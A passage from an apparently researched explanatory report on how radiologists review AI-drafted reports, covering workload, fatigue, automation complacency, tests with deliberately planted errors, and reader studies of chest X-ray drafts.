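The radiologist can therefore stop 48 minutes earlier or read 18 more X-rays. Someone has to read those 18 X-rays, and reading them sooner may help patients whose reports would have waited until the next day. But the heavier load may also raise the error rate per report.

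### Reading CT scans at double speed

*The tradeoff dilemma* (Keen, 2015) describes a small experiment at a New Jersey hospital in which Sokolovskaya and colleagues tested the effect of reading speed. Five experienced radiologists reported CT scans of the abdomen and pelvis, drawn from a set of 53. Each reported 12 scans at normal speed, which averaged about 10 minutes per scan, and 12 others of similar difficulty in half their usual time. Another experienced radiologist then reviewed the reports.

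The five radiologists had 6 major misses in 60 readings (10%) at normal speed and 16 in 60 (27%) at double speed. Five of those 16 were in the easiest group of scans, which had no complex findings, so hurrying affected easy cases too.

The experiment is too small to show how large the effect is. Even if the 60 readings at each speed were independent, the true increase could be anywhere from about 3 to 30 percentage points. They aren't fully independent, because they come from only five radiologists, and one of the five didn't have more major misses at double speed. The radiologists also read different scans at each speed, and the scans they read quickly may have been somewhat harder.

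Doubling the speed is also far more extreme than the change in the example, where the radiologist reads 18% more X-rays per hour. And the radiologists in the experiment had to fit both looking and dictating into half the time, whereas a draft mainly removes dictation. In the Aachen eye-tracking experiment, the more experienced readers looked at the image for about as long with AI entries as without them. The speed experiment is mainly a reason for concern about drafts if radiologists save time partly by looking less, and a department can't tell from average reporting times whether they do.

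Reading speed probably affects accuracy less for X-rays than for CT. According to *Computed tomographic colonography*, radiologists may be able to read simple examinations quickly with little loss of accuracy, but reading complex ones such as CT scans faster commonly reduces it. A department that safely raises its X-ray quota after introducing drafts may not be able to safely raise its CT quota by the same percentage.

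The effect of speed is harder to see in everyday work. AuntMinnieEurope's *Does reporting speed matter when it comes to errors?* describes a comparison between reports with discrepancies and control reports. The 27 CT reports with discrepancies took 25.8 minutes on average, and the controls took 25.0. For 30 X-rays, the averages were 1.2 and 1.0 minutes. These samples are too small to rule out a real difference.

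Difficult cases can also hide the effect of haste, because they take longer and produce more errors. Diagnostic Imaging's *Study Assesses Contributing Factors to Diagnostic Errors in Neuroradiology* reports that radiologists spent an average of 16.3 minutes on examinations with errors and 14.8 minutes on those without. The extra time is unlikely to have caused the errors.

### Errors on busy shifts

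The largest study of workload comes from a teleradiology practice, whose radiologists read scans remotely for hospitals. *Effect of Shift Schedule and Volume on Interpretive Accuracy* (Hanna et al., 2018) analysed 2.9 million examinations from 2015, of which 4,294 (0.15%) had a major discrepancy. Shifts with a major discrepancy averaged 119 examinations, compared with 68 for all shifts.

This doesn't show that busy radiologists are more likely to make an error on any given examination. A shift with 200 examinations offers four times as many chances of an error as a shift with 50, so shifts with errors will tend to be large ones even if the risk per examination never changes. With a constant risk, their average volume would be about

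(mean² + SD²) / mean = (67.6² + 60.2²) / 67.6 ≈ 121

where the mean and SD (standard deviation, a measure of spread) are those of all shifts. The observed average of 119 is almost exactly what this predicts.

Longer shifts may also have more major discrepancies mainly because they include more examinations. Health Imaging reports that shifts with a major discrepancy lasted 9.0 hours on average, compared with 8.0 for other shifts. If the number of examinations rises in proportion to shift length and the risk per examination is constant, shifts with a major discrepancy would average about 8.8 hours.

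Hanna and colleagues also found that errors were more common late in shifts, with a peak between 10 and 12 hours. A higher number of scans read in those hours can't easily explain the peak, since many shifts end before then. However, it is unclear what the study's published figure of 8.97 hours measures. The abstract gives it as the average time into the shift at which errors occurred, while Health Imaging gives it as the average length of shifts with errors. Both could be right only if nearly all the errors came at the end of a shift. The effect of long shifts is also hard to separate from that of time of day, because teleradiology practices read many scans overnight, when the eleventh hour of a shift may be five in the morning.

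A smaller study by Ruutiainen and colleagues, described by Taylor-Phillips and Stinton, avoids the counting problem by comparing error rates. It covered 8,062 examinations read by 10 residents who worked more than 10 hours at a stretch. The rate of major discrepancies was 2% in the last two hours of the shift and 1% before that. The time of day could still explain some of the difference.

*Shift Volume Directly Impacts Neuroradiology Error Rate* (Ivanovic, Broadhead and colleagues, 2024) also gives error rates per examination, calculated from seven years of CT and MRI reports by the neuroradiologists at one American academic hospital.

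| Examinations in the shift | Errors found per 1,000 examinations | Odds of an error compared with the quietest shifts |
|---|---|---|
| 24 or fewer | 1.59 | 1 |
| 25–66 | 2.44 | 1.54 |
| 67–90 | 3.03 | 1.91 |
| 91 or more | 2.07 | 1.30 (not statistically significant) |

The apparent improvement on the busiest shifts probably means little, because there were few such shifts. When Ivanovic and colleagues divided the shifts differently, those with 19 or fewer examinations had the lowest rate, at 1.34 per 1,000. The paper describes the rate of 3.03 as 226% higher than this, but it is 126% higher, or 2.26 times as high. Bringing the overall rate of 2.36 down to 1.34 would cut errors by 43%, not the paper's 57%. The rates also count only errors the hospital found, through corrected reports and spot checks of three examinations per shift, so the true rates must be higher.

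Ivanovic and colleagues recommend a limit of 19 to 26 examinations per shift, but their data don't support such a precise limit. They tried many cut-offs and kept the most statistically significant ones, which tends to exaggerate the differences between groups. They also didn't adjust for shift length, which ranged from 6 to 12 hours, so the same number of examinations could mean twice the hourly workload.

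Case mix could bias the result. The study underestimates the effect of volume if busy shifts contain many normal head CTs, which are easy to read, and overestimates it if they contain more seriously ill patients. Radiology Business reports that in an earlier study by the same group, weekend work was itself associated with errors, and higher volume was associated with them only on weekdays. The smaller number of weekend examinations may explain this.

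Comparing different kinds of error removes one of these problems. AuntMinnie's *Higher neuro reading volume leads to more diagnostic errors* reports that shifts with a missed finding averaged 49.5 examinations, while shifts with a misinterpreted finding averaged 43.3. Busier shifts offer more chances for both kinds of error, so the number of chances can't explain this gap. A heavier workload may therefore increase missed findings more than misinterpretations, though differences in case mix could also be responsible. If the same is true when radiologists review drafts, extra cases should mainly increase the number of omissions they fail to catch.

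A shift's total workload can also hide short busy periods. Radiology Business describes a study in which residents had more discrepancies on busy shifts and at busy moments within a shift. A department that introduces AI drafts and monitors only the daily total could miss an evening rush, when radiologists have little time to check the drafts.

Existing guidelines on reading speed differ too much to show how many more scans a radiologist could safely read with an AI draft. Ivanovic and colleagues cite a British recommendation from 2012 of up to six CT or MRI scans an hour, or two if they are complex, and a Japanese one from 2022 of up to four examinations an hour. The American College of Radiology has set no limit.

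### Accuracy after a day's work

Laboratory experiments can control for case mix by having radiologists read the same images when rested and when tired. In *Long radiology workdays reduce detection and accommodation accuracy* (Krupinski, Berbaum and colleagues, 2010), 40 radiologists and residents looked for fractures in 60 bone examinations before and after a day of clinical work. After work, they reported more fatigue and their eyes focused less accurately. Their detection accuracy, measured as the area under the ROC curve, fell from 0.885 to 0.852. This measure is the chance that a reader finds a randomly chosen image with a fracture more suspicious than one without, so guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect reader scores 1. Krupinski told Diagnostic Imaging that the difference was "small, on the order of 4%".

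Later results vary. Krupinski, Berbaum and Caldwell, in *Do Long Radiology Workdays Affect Nodule Detection in Dynamic CT Interpretation?*, also found that radiologists detected lung nodules less accurately after work. According to Taylor-Phillips and Stinton, only the residents' accuracy fell, from 79% to 75%. In another experiment, 20 radiologists who had worked for eight hours detected major fractures on trauma CT scans about as well as 20 who had not (0.945 and 0.944). Night work had a much larger effect. When 12 radiologists and residents read bone X-rays, their accuracy was 0.926 during the day and 0.806 after an overnight shift.

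Tired radiologists may also need more time. *Human Factors and Human-Computer Considerations in Teleradiology and Telepathology* describes an eye-tracking study that used some of the fracture images. At the end of the day, readers viewed images for longer and took longer to look at the fracture, but search time didn't change in the nodule experiment. If fatigue slows the search, a quota based on an average of 160 seconds will be hardest to meet safely at the end of a shift.

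Long stretches of repetitive reading don't always reduce accuracy. Taylor-Phillips and Stinton describe their randomised trial, which used data from more than a million women in the English breast screening programme. Two readers assessed each batch of about 35 mammograms, either in the same order or with one of them reading the batch backwards. If alertness fell during a batch, readers working in opposite orders should have caught more cancers, because they would have been least alert on different mammograms. But detection was almost identical in the two groups (odds ratio 1.01). This is strong evidence about fatigue within a single batch, but the trial didn't test fatigue at the end of a ten-hour shift.

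None of these experiments tested radiologists who read more cases in the same hours, as in the example. If drafts let them go home 48 minutes earlier, the drafts may reduce fatigue. If they stay and read 118 X-rays instead, they do less dictation but make more diagnostic decisions per hour. That could be more tiring, although no study seems to have measured it.

### Monitoring automation while doing other work

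In research on automation, **complacency** means monitoring a machine too little because one assumes it is working well. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, described their results as the first experimental evidence that complacency makes people miss a machine's failures. They studied 40 people in four 30-minute sessions on a computer flight simulation. The participants steered and managed the fuel by hand while an automated system monitored for malfunctions. The system missed some malfunctions, and the participants had to catch those.

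Some participants used a system that detected malfunctions at a constant rate, either low or high, while for others the rate switched between low and high every 10 minutes. After about 20 minutes, participants with the constant system were much worse than the others at noticing malfunctions it had missed. When monitoring was their only task, however, participants caught missed malfunctions efficiently, regardless of the system's reliability.

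This result comes from comparing constant with changing reliability, so it doesn't show that people monitor a highly reliable machine worse than an unreliable one. A drafting model is probably more like the constant system, since its error rate may stay much the same for months until the vendor updates it.

In *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), Parasuraman and Manzey reviewed the research that followed and concluded that complacency occurs when other tasks compete with monitoring for a person's attention. It affects experts as well as novices, and simple practice doesn't remove it. They also found that training and instructions don't prevent automation bias, so reminding radiologists to check drafts carefully is unlikely to be enough. Very experienced radiologists resisted the false aneurysm marks described earlier, but their knowledge of brain scans may have helped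 them more than practice at monitoring software.

Participants in the flight simulation could ignore the monitoring task for minutes, whereas a radiologist handles one draft at a time and has to look at the image anyway. But radiologists also have to divide their attention between searching the image, checking the text, answering phone calls and keeping up with a growing list of cases. Checking the text is probably the easiest of these to cut short, because the report doesn't show how carefully it was checked. Wickens, Clegg and colleagues, in *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation*, associate complacency with missing advice and automation bias with wrong advice. On that view, complacent radiologists would be especially likely to sign drafts with omissions.

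Even a careful check of the text alone takes a large share of the 160 seconds available for each report. In *Large Language Model–Assisted Radiology Report Quality Assurance* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), three radiologists tried to find and classify the errors in 300 reports without seeing the images. They took an average of 56 to 68 seconds per report and correctly identified and classified only 45% to 67% of the errors, although every report contained at least one. At that pace, checking the text of 118 reports would take about two hours of the radiologist's 5 hours 15 minutes. Two-thirds of the test reports were for CT or MRI scans, so X-ray drafts should be quicker to check than many of them.

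### More cases and more accurate drafts

If these findings carry over to drafts, both extra cases and better software should increase the share of draft errors that remain in signed reports. Extra cases leave less time to check each draft, and better software makes errors rarer, so radiologists expect them less. Taylor-Phillips and Stinton describe a similar "prevalence effect" in image reading, where radiologists detect a smaller share of abnormalities when abnormalities are rare.

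The model from the previous section, in which a radiologist checks a statement only if *p* × *L* > *c*, leads to the same prediction. Better software lowers *p*, the expected chance of an error. A long list of waiting cases raises *c*, the value of the time that checking takes, because the radiologist could spend that time on the next patient.

A higher survival rate doesn't necessarily mean more errors in signed reports, because better drafts contain fewer errors. If the number of errors in drafts halves, signed errors fall unless the survival rate at least doubles. The following table uses invented rates to show how fewer draft errors and a higher survival rate can offset each other.

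| | X-rays per shift | Errors per 100 drafts | Survival rate | Signed errors per shift | Signed errors per 100 reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 100 | 10 | 12% | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| More cases, equally careful review | 118 | 10 | 12% | 1.4 | 1.2 |
| More cases, less careful review | 118 | 10 | 18% | 2.1 | 1.8 |
| More cases, less careful review, better drafts | 118 | 5 | 18% | 1.1 | 0.9 |

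In the last row, radiologists let through a larger share of the errors than at the start, but each patient is less likely to receive a faulty report. A department that looked only at the survival rate would think things had become worse, but if it looked only at signed errors, it wouldn't notice that its radiologists were checking less carefully. Less careful checking could become a serious problem if a software update made the drafts worse.

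No published experiment seems to have varied both workload and the number of errors in drafts, so the effect on how many errors survive review remains a prediction. To test it, researchers would need radiologists to review drafts at a normal and a faster pace, with errors common in some sets and rare in others. They would also need readings without drafts at both paces, because hurried radiologists miss more even without a draft.

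Until there is such a test, a department could use part of the time saved for extra cases and the rest for searching each X-ray before opening the draft. Going by the Aachen figures, this search would take about 12 seconds, raising the time per X-ray from 160 seconds to 172. The radiologist could then read 109 X-rays in the original 5 hours 15 minutes, compared with 118 with drafts but no initial search, and 100 without drafts.

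## Testing reviewers with planted errors

Measuring a survival rate requires knowing which statements in the drafts were wrong. For ordinary drafts, this takes two independent readings of every image and a third radiologist to settle disagreements. An experimenter can instead plant an error by changing one statement in a correct draft, then check whether the error remains after a radiologist reviews and signs the report. Planted errors are also called seeded errors, and a draft that contains one is a seeded draft.

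Planting errors also avoids many arguments about what counts as an error. In *Generative Large Language Models Trained for Detecting Errors in Radiology Reports* (2025), two radiologists judged possible errors that language models had flagged, 50 of each kind. Both accepted 30 of the 50 left-right errors, and at least one accepted 38. For errors about change over time, both accepted only 15, while at least one accepted 46. A survival rate based on errors like these would depend heavily on who judged them.

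The experimenter can also give some radiologists a draft report with the error and others a draft for the same case without it. If the experimenter assigns the drafts at random, a consistent difference between the two groups' signed reports must come from the error, not from the difficulty of the image.

### Proofreading without the images

Several experiments have given reviewers only the text of a report. Gertz and colleagues planted 150 errors in 100 of 200 reports on X-rays, CT and MRI scans (*Potential of GPT-4 for Detecting Errors in Radiology Reports*, 2024). Kim, Kim and colleagues planted errors in copies of 300 head CT reports (*Large-Scale Validation of the Feasibility of GPT-4 as a Proofreading Tool*, 2025). Shen, Wu and colleagues tested 12 radiologists on 100 Chinese emergency reports, half of which contained a total of 64 planted errors (*Error Detection in Emergency Radiology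 Reports Using a Large Language Model*, 2026). All three teams mainly studied language models as proofreaders, but they also reported how human reviewers did.

| Experiment | Reviewers | Planted errors caught | Time per report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gertz and colleagues | 2 senior radiologists | 89.3% on average | 25 s for the fastest of the six |
| | 2 attendings | 80.0% on average | |
| | 2 residents | 80.0% on average | |
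| Kim and colleagues | Radiologists and neurologists | 33–69% of factual errors | 82–121 s |
| Shen and colleagues | 4 senior radiologists | 72–94% | 109–193 s for all twelve |
| | 4 attendings | 66–70% | |
| | 4 residents | 36–53% | |

Individual radiologists in the study by Gertz and colleagues differed more than a reader would guess from the averages. One of the two senior radiologists caught 142 of the 150 errors (95%), so the other must have caught about 126 (84%).

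How many errors reviewers catch also depends on the kind of error. The low rates in the head CT experiment are for factual errors, such as a wrong location or measurement. According to *GPT-4 as a Proofreading Tool for Head CT Reports*, a trade summary, human readers did about as well as GPT-4 on errors of interpretation, of which GPT-4 caught 84%. In the Chinese experiment, the 12 radiologists together caught about 73% of left-right errors but only 55% of a mixed group that included wrong dates and units. Of the four residents, one caught only 5 of the 18 left-right errors and another caught only 7.

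A reader can catch these errors without an image only because the report contradicts itself or makes no sense. Shen and colleagues give the example of a report whose findings describe a bone fragment in the left little finger and whose impression puts it in the right. If an AI draft named the wrong hand in both places, proofreading would not reveal the error. In these experiments, "omission" means a missing word ("fracture" for "no fracture") or a finding that the impression leaves out, not a nodule that the whole report fails to mention. *Agentic artificial intelligence in radiology workflow*, a review, likewise notes that software that compares the words with the image can catch errors that text-only tools cannot detect.

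These detection rates therefore can't predict how many errors in AI drafts remain after review. They do suggest that contradictions are easy to miss, because even readers with no other task missed many of them. One example of a contradiction is a false pneumothorax that a radiologist has deleted from the findings but left in the impression.

### The Harvard pilot

Acosta, Dogra and colleagues (2024), in *The Impact of AI Assistance on Radiology Reporting*, gave reviewers the images as well. Their three readers, one board-certified radiologist and two residents, each reported the same 20 chest CT scans from CT-RATE, a public collection. The scans were in two groups of ten, matched for complexity and for the patients' age and sex. Each reader started from a normal template for one group and a draft for the other, and the researchers varied which group got the drafts.

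GPT-4 wrote the drafts from text alone, inserting the findings from each scan's original report into a normal template. For half of the scans, it then introduced one to three errors, such as false findings and omissions. The reporting software highlighted every abnormal finding in the draft, whether true or false. After the readers signed their reports, an independent radiologist counted the clinically significant errors in them.

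| | Simulated AI draft | Normal template |
|---|---|---|
| Signed reports | 30 | 29 |
| Clinically significant errors per report | 0.27 | 0.38 |
| Median reporting time | 435 s | 573 s |

The difference in errors was not statistically significant. The averages correspond to only 8 errors with drafts and 11 with templates. Even if all 19 errors were independent, the data would be consistent with anything from about 70% fewer errors with drafts to about 75% more.

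The median time fell by 24% overall, and it fell for each reader. But one reader's mean time rose from 947 to 1,015 seconds, so a few drafts probably slowed that reader down considerably. All three found the system easy to use. They rated their likelihood of recommending it to colleagues at 5, 9 and 10 out of 10. Four of the seven authors, including a co-founder, work part-time for a2z Radiology AI, which makes a2z-Drafter.

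Acosta and colleagues don't report how many of the planted errors survived. The eight errors in the reports that began as drafts could include planted errors that a reader left in, findings that a reader missed unaided, and mistakes that a reader introduced. The total does set a rough limit. About 15 of the 30 drafts would have been seeded, and at an average of two errors each they would have contained about 30. If all eight remaining errors were planted ones, 27% survived. If none were, no clinically significant planted error survived. (Trivial planted errors could have survived in either case, since the independent radiologist didn't count them.)

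Even with better reporting, the sample would have been too small. If the true survival rate were 18% per draft, the readers would still have had a 5% chance of correcting all 15 seeded drafts (0.82^15 ≈ 0.05). A perfect result would therefore rule out only survival rates above about 18%. The department could still be signing one in six of its draft errors, which is too many to call its review safe.

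The highlighting probably helped readers catch fabricated or misplaced findings but not omissions. It drew their eyes to findings in the draft, which they then had a good chance of checking, whereas an omission left only an ordinary normal sentence in plain text. Radiologists might miss more fabricated findings at a hospital whose software doesn't highlight findings. If a hospital adopts the highlighting, they might miss more omissions if they start to treat plain text as already checked.

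The normal template can serve as a control because, on an abnormal scan, it wrongly states that everything is normal. A planted omission changes one sentence of the AI draft back to the template's wording, so readers in both groups see the same false sentence. If they correct it less often in the AI draft, the cause must be something else about that draft, such as the highlighted findings around it or the reader's trust in it. This comparison would isolate omission blindness, but it requires results for each planted error and many more than 20 scans.

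Real CT drafts may also be much worse than these simulated ones. *RadMatch* used a language model to compare drafts from 13 CT models with radiologists' reports. On CT-RATE, the collection that the pilot used, the best model's drafts averaged 1.67 significant errors. A fixed normal template, identical for every patient, averaged 2.11. Across four collections of CT scans, a model's drafts were worse than the template in 38 of 41 tests. The pilot's drafts averaged only about one planted error, so its readers may have had an easier job than reviewers of real drafts would. Some of the errors counted in *RadMatch* may be true findings that the original radiologist left out, though probably not enough to change the overall result.

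### Planted errors that nobody minds

A reviewer may leave a planted error in a report because they didn't notice it or didn't think it mattered. *RadMatch* shows how often reviewers can notice an error and decide it doesn't matter. The researchers had a language model make three rewritten copies of each of 100 CT reports and plant up to seven errors in each copy, all meant to be clinically significant. Two of four board-certified radiologists then compared each copy with the original report, without seeing the images or knowing which errors the model had planted.

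The radiologists logged 1,582 errors in 600 readings and rated 29% of them significant. Most of the errors they logged were hallucinated findings, and they judged 71% of those insignificant, often because the added finding was benign. Two radiologists read each of the 1,072 planted errors, which gave them 2,144 chances to log a significant error. They logged about 460, or roughly one for every five chances.

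The radiologists logged only three errors, none of them significant, in 32 readings of the 16 copies without planted errors. On the copies with planted errors, they logged on average only 70–84% as many errors as had been planted, although they had the correct report beside them. These percentages aren't exact detection rates, because nobody matched the logged errors to the planted ones, and the radiologists may have noticed some changes that they didn't consider errors.

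If a department planted errors in this way, its survival rate would mostly measure how often radiologists leave in trivial additions. A radiologist who leaves in a harmless extra cyst to save time may have made a reasonable choice. Radiologists therefore need to grade the significance of each error before the test. Each error needs more than one grader, because the radiologists in *RadMatch* agreed much less about the number of significant errors in a copy than about the total number (0.40 versus 0.69, where 1 means perfect agreement in ranking).

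### When errors are rare

If the prevalence effect known from image reading also applies to checking drafts, radiologists will catch a larger share of the errors in a test full of them than they do at work. A radiologist who has found nothing wrong in the last 50 drafts has little reason to expect an error in the next one, and may spend less time checking it or need stronger evidence before changing it.

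Planted errors are usually common in the test sets. They were in half of the reports in Gertz and colleagues' study, half of those in the Chinese experiment and half of the scans in the Harvard pilot. The mammography experiment with wrong AI ratings had errors in 12 of its last 40 cases. By contrast, when Kim and colleagues ran GPT-4 on 10,000 unaltered head CT reports that physicians had judged error-free, it found 96 real errors, about one per 100 reports, and it may have missed others. Shen and colleagues warn that their detection rates come from a set enriched with errors and don't represent routine practice.

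The mix of planted errors can also be unrealistic. Left-right errors made up 18 of the 64 planted errors (28%) in the Chinese test set, but only six of the 117 errors (5%) that a language model found in 800 everyday reports and two senior radiologists confirmed. The most common errors in the everyday reports were omissions, at 56. Since the radiologists in the test were better at catching left-right errors than omissions, a more realistic mix would probably have lowered their overall score. Reporting a separate detection rate for each type of error avoids this problem.

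For AI drafts, however, planting errors in half of the reports may not be too many. If chest CT drafts really have more than one significant error each, errors would be too rare in such a test. For a chest X-ray model with errors in 10% of its drafts, they would be five times too common. A department can set a realistic rate only after it has measured the errors in its own drafts.

Planting errors at a realistic rate can make a test take much longer. Suppose a test needs 250 readings of seeded drafts. If half of the drafts are seeded, radiologists have to read 500. At 160 seconds each, roughly the Northwestern average for X-rays with drafts, this takes 22 hours. If only 10% are seeded, they have to read 2,500, which takes 111 hours.

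A department could run most of its test with errors in half of the drafts and a smaller part with errors in 10%, and see whether a larger share of errors survives review when they are rarer. *A Multimodal AI Assistant for Longitudinal Chest X-Ray Reporting* used a similar division for a different purpose, evaluating 300 X-rays chosen to reflect the normal clinical mix and 300 chosen to include rare and wrongly placed tubes and lines. Keeping two such sets separate lets a department study rare errors without distorting its main estimate.

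### A test for a department of ten radiologists

Suppose a department with ten radiologists wants to know how well they review chest X-ray drafts. It should use old X-rays whose final reports went out long ago, so that no planted error can reach a patient. Two radiologists who won't take part in the test first agree on what each X-ray shows. They then correct the model's draft before planting errors in it, so that it contains no others. Otherwise the drafts would also contain unknown errors, like the 96 found in supposedly error-free reports.

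**Error types.** The two radiologists plant fabricated findings, misplaced findings and omissions in equal numbers, copying mistakes that the department's model makes. *RadMatch* found a peculiar one in a CT model called Merlin, which reported a hysterectomy in 86% of scans whose original report described a prostate. Radiologists may quickly learn to delete an error like that, so a test with more varied, invented errors could underestimate how many of the model's errors they catch.

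*Towards Better Aligned LLM Judges for Radiology Report Evaluation across Modalities* (2026) planted errors to test language models and gives useful rules for wording them. Each altered sentence contains one error, the change affects the meaning and not just the phrasing, and the report still reads naturally after a finding is removed. If the impression repeats the altered statement, the radiologists need to change it there too, or a reviewer could catch the error by proofreading alone.

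Both radiologists check the image to confirm that the planted statement is wrong and could change the patient's care. They drop any error they disagree on.

Most test drafts contain one planted error. If a draft contains several, a reviewer who catches the first may become suspicious of the rest of it, or may feel that the job is done and stop looking. A few drafts with two errors could show which happens, but the department should analyse those drafts separately.

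The department prepares 75 X-rays in three forms: with a draft containing planted errors, with a correct draft and with no draft. Each radiologist reads every X-ray once, 25 in each form, and the form of each X-ray varies between radiologists. The department needs the readings without a draft to calculate excess survival, and the readings with a correct draft to measure how often radiologists delete true statements. In the Chinese experiment, even the reviewers who worked without images raised false alarms on 2–8% of reports.

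The radiologists know that drafts may contain errors, as they should in ordinary work, but not how many or what kind. A scorer then checks each signed report without knowing which version of the draft the radiologist saw. Acosta and colleagues don't say whether their scorer knew the version. The scorer also needs a rule, set in advance, for errors that the radiologist softened but didn't remove, such as "possible small pneumothorax".

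**Debriefing.** Afterwards, the department shows each radiologist the errors they signed, next to the image. It asks whether they never looked at that part of the image, looked and saw nothing wrong, or noticed the error and thought it too minor to correct. People don't always remember where they looked, but their answers help the department decide whether images-first review is worth trying.

The department should not use the results to rank its radiologists. If a radiologist signs 5 of 25 seeded drafts unchanged, his or her true rate of signing such drafts unchanged could be anywhere from about 9% to 39%.

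### How many readings are enough

The number of readings needed to estimate a survival rate *p* to within a margin *d*, with 95% confidence, is approximately

*n* = 1.96² × *p*(1 − *p*) / *d*²

Estimating a rate of about 20% with a margin of error of 5 percentage points requires 1.96² × 0.2 × 0.8 / 0.05², or 246, readings of drafts with planted errors. With the pilot's 15 readings, the margin would be about 20 points.

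The formula assumes that every reading is independent. But 100 readings by one careless radiologist say little about other radiologists. The aneurysm experiment described earlier had 360 readings, for instance, but they came from nine readers and 20 scans. To allow for this, statisticians multiply *n* by a design effect:

1 + (*m* − 1) × ρ

Here *m* is the number of readings by each radiologist, and ρ measures how much more alike two readings by the same radiologist are than two readings by different ones. ρ is 0 if all radiologists are equally good and 1 if each catches either every error or none. The spread among the 12 radiologists in the Chinese experiment implies a ρ of about 0.11. With ten readings each and a ρ of 0.1, the design effect is 1.9, and the test needs about 467 readings, spread over 47 radiologists.

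Few departments have 47 radiologists, and having fewer people read more drafts only partly compensates. With ten radiologists and a ρ of 0.1, the margin would not fall below about 8 points however many drafts they read, because ten people are a small sample of the profession. But a department usually wants to know only how well its own ten radiologists do. If all ten take part equally, differences between them no longer add to the uncertainty, and about 246 readings are enough.

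The design above has 250 seeded readings, just over that number. But three or four radiologists see each planted error, and some errors are harder to spot than others. If readings of the same error are as alike as readings by the same radiologist, the margin widens from 5 points to about 5.5. The test takes about 35 hours of reading, or three and a half hours for each radiologist. Preparing the drafts takes extra time.

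More detailed questions require more readings. With about 83 readings for each type of error, the margin for a single type is about 9 points, so the test could distinguish survival rates of 5% and 30% but not 15% and 20%. Excess survival also takes more readings to measure because it is the difference between two uncertain rates. If 20% of errors survive with drafts and radiologists make the same errors in 10% of unaided readings, measuring the excess to within 5 points would take about 384 independent readings with seeded drafts and another 384 without drafts. With 250 of each, the margin is about 6 points, so a measured excess of 10 points could mean a true excess of 4 to 16 points.

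## Reader studies with real AI drafts

Experimenters who plant errors in drafts know the right answer for each one, but they also choose how common the errors are and how hard they are to spot. In a study with real drafts, both depend on the model. The model's errors may also occur on the images that radiologists find hard, which a planted error on an easy image can't reproduce. In the lung pathology trial described earlier, the AI and the doctors mostly failed on the same cases.

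But most reader studies of real drafts did not include the independent readings needed to find the drafts' errors. They timed the radiologists and graded the finished reports, which can show whether drafts help overall but not how many draft errors remain in the reports radiologists sign.

### 758 chest X-rays with and without drafts

Eun Kyoung Hong's team published the best-known of these studies in *Radiology* in March 2025. Five radiologists reported 758 chest X-rays from PadChest, a public collection, first from scratch and then by editing drafts from AIRead. According to Health Imaging's *Generative AI increases efficiency, quality of radiology reports*, two thoracic radiologists with more than 20 years' experience scored the reports from both sessions.

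With AI drafts, average reading time fell 42%, from 34.2 to 19.8 seconds per X-ray. On five-point scales, the median score stayed at 5 for agreement with the report and 4.5 for its quality, though the lower quartile of both rose from 4 to 4.5. Some of the time saved may come from practice or from remembering the images, because all five radiologists first read the X-rays without drafts.

The team checked the accuracy of individual findings on 258 of the X-rays. With drafts, the radiologists' sensitivity rose from 84.3% to 90.8% for a widened mediastinum (the space between the lungs) and from 77.7% to 87.4% for pleural lesions. Diagnostic Imaging's *Study: Generative AI Model Reduces CXR Reading Time by 42 Percent* also reports larger gains for consolidation (56.8% to 74.7%) and lung opacity (28.8% to 51.3%), and a drop for nodules (86.7% to 80%).

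The nodule figure could be the most important result in the study, but it's unclear what it measures. Diagnostic Imaging attributes the 80% to AI-assisted reading in one place and to the software itself in another. If it describes the assisted radiologists, they missed about 50% more nodules than they did alone (20% against 13.3%), as omission blindness would cause. If it describes the software, it shows only that the drafts left out more nodules than the radiologists did when working alone, and the radiologists may have added them back. The two large gains could be ambiguous in the same way, since neither Health Imaging nor AuntMinnie's *Generative AI model validated in chest x-ray study* mentions them.

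The differences between the five radiologists also shrank.

| | Range without drafts | Range with drafts |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 54.2–80.7% | 71.1–80.8% |
| Specificity | 84.9–93.4% | 85.2–87.3% |

The least sensitive radiologist therefore gained at least 17 percentage points, while the most sensitive gained almost nothing. But the radiologist with the best specificity wrongly reported 6.6% of absent findings when working alone and at least 12.7% with drafts. An average across the group could easily hide that increase. A radiologist who reports few findings would have both low sensitivity and high specificity, so one person may account for much of both the gain in sensitivity and the rise in false alarms.

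One X-ray from the study shows how such convergence happens. Without the draft, three of the five radiologists reported a nodule. The draft described "scattered pulmonary granulomatous calcifications", which are usually harmless scars from an old infection. Four of the five adopted that wording when they used the draft, and only one still reported a nodule. The published caption doesn't give the correct diagnosis, so the draft may have spared the patient a follow-up CT scan or led radiologists to drop a correct finding.

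Accounts of the study give no separate results for X-rays with faulty drafts, although there must have been many. RSNA reports Hong's own estimate, based on several published studies, that 15–20% of AI-generated reports contain hallucinations or unsupported statements. At that rate, 114 to 152 of the 758 drafts would have been faulty. Five radiologists read each one, so there would have been roughly 570 to 760 readings of faulty drafts, compared with about 15 readings of drafts with planted errors in the Harvard pilot by Acosta and colleagues. If the team kept the drafts and the edited reports, someone could still calculate a survival rate for the errors by having independent radiologists check the drafts against the images.

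One radiologist, whom Hong's team describe as sceptical of the drafts throughout, was slower with them than without them. It would help to know whether the extra time went into catching errors that the others signed. The Aachen readers' edits showed that scepticism alone does not ensure that a reader catches such errors.

The study also has commercial ties. According to AuntMinnie, the team included researchers from Soombit.ai, which makes AIRead, and from Kakaocorp. *Artificial Intelligence Versus Human Interpretation in Diagnostic Radiology*, a systematic review, reports that the corresponding author disclosed an employment relationship with the developer.

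### Seven batches of drafts

Hong's team then studied what happens as radiologists get used to drafts. Five radiologists read 756 public chest X-rays in seven batches, and two others assessed the results. The drafts contained findings but no impression. Radiology Business' *Radiologists see significant reduction in reading times with AI-generated reports* reports that between the start and end of the study, average reading time fell from 25.8 to 19.3 seconds, and the share of drafts that radiologists approved without any edit rose from 54.6% to 60.2%.

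The 25% fall in reading time is the difference between radiologists' early and late readings, all done with AI drafts. Applied Radiology's *AI-Generated Radiology Reports Show Promise in Reducing Reading Times* (2025) presents the fall as the effect of the drafts, but the radiologists might also have become faster at reporting this set of X-rays without them.

The two studies may overlap. Press accounts call the model in the seven-batch study KARA-CXR, from Kakao Brain, and the one in the 758-image study AIRead, from Soombit.ai. These are probably versions of the same product, since AuntMinnie's *Radiologists deem AI x-ray reports clinically acceptable* attributes KARA-CXR to Soombit.ai. The studies may also share readers and images. Both had five radiologists and two assessors, and 756 of the 758 X-rays would make seven equal batches of 108.

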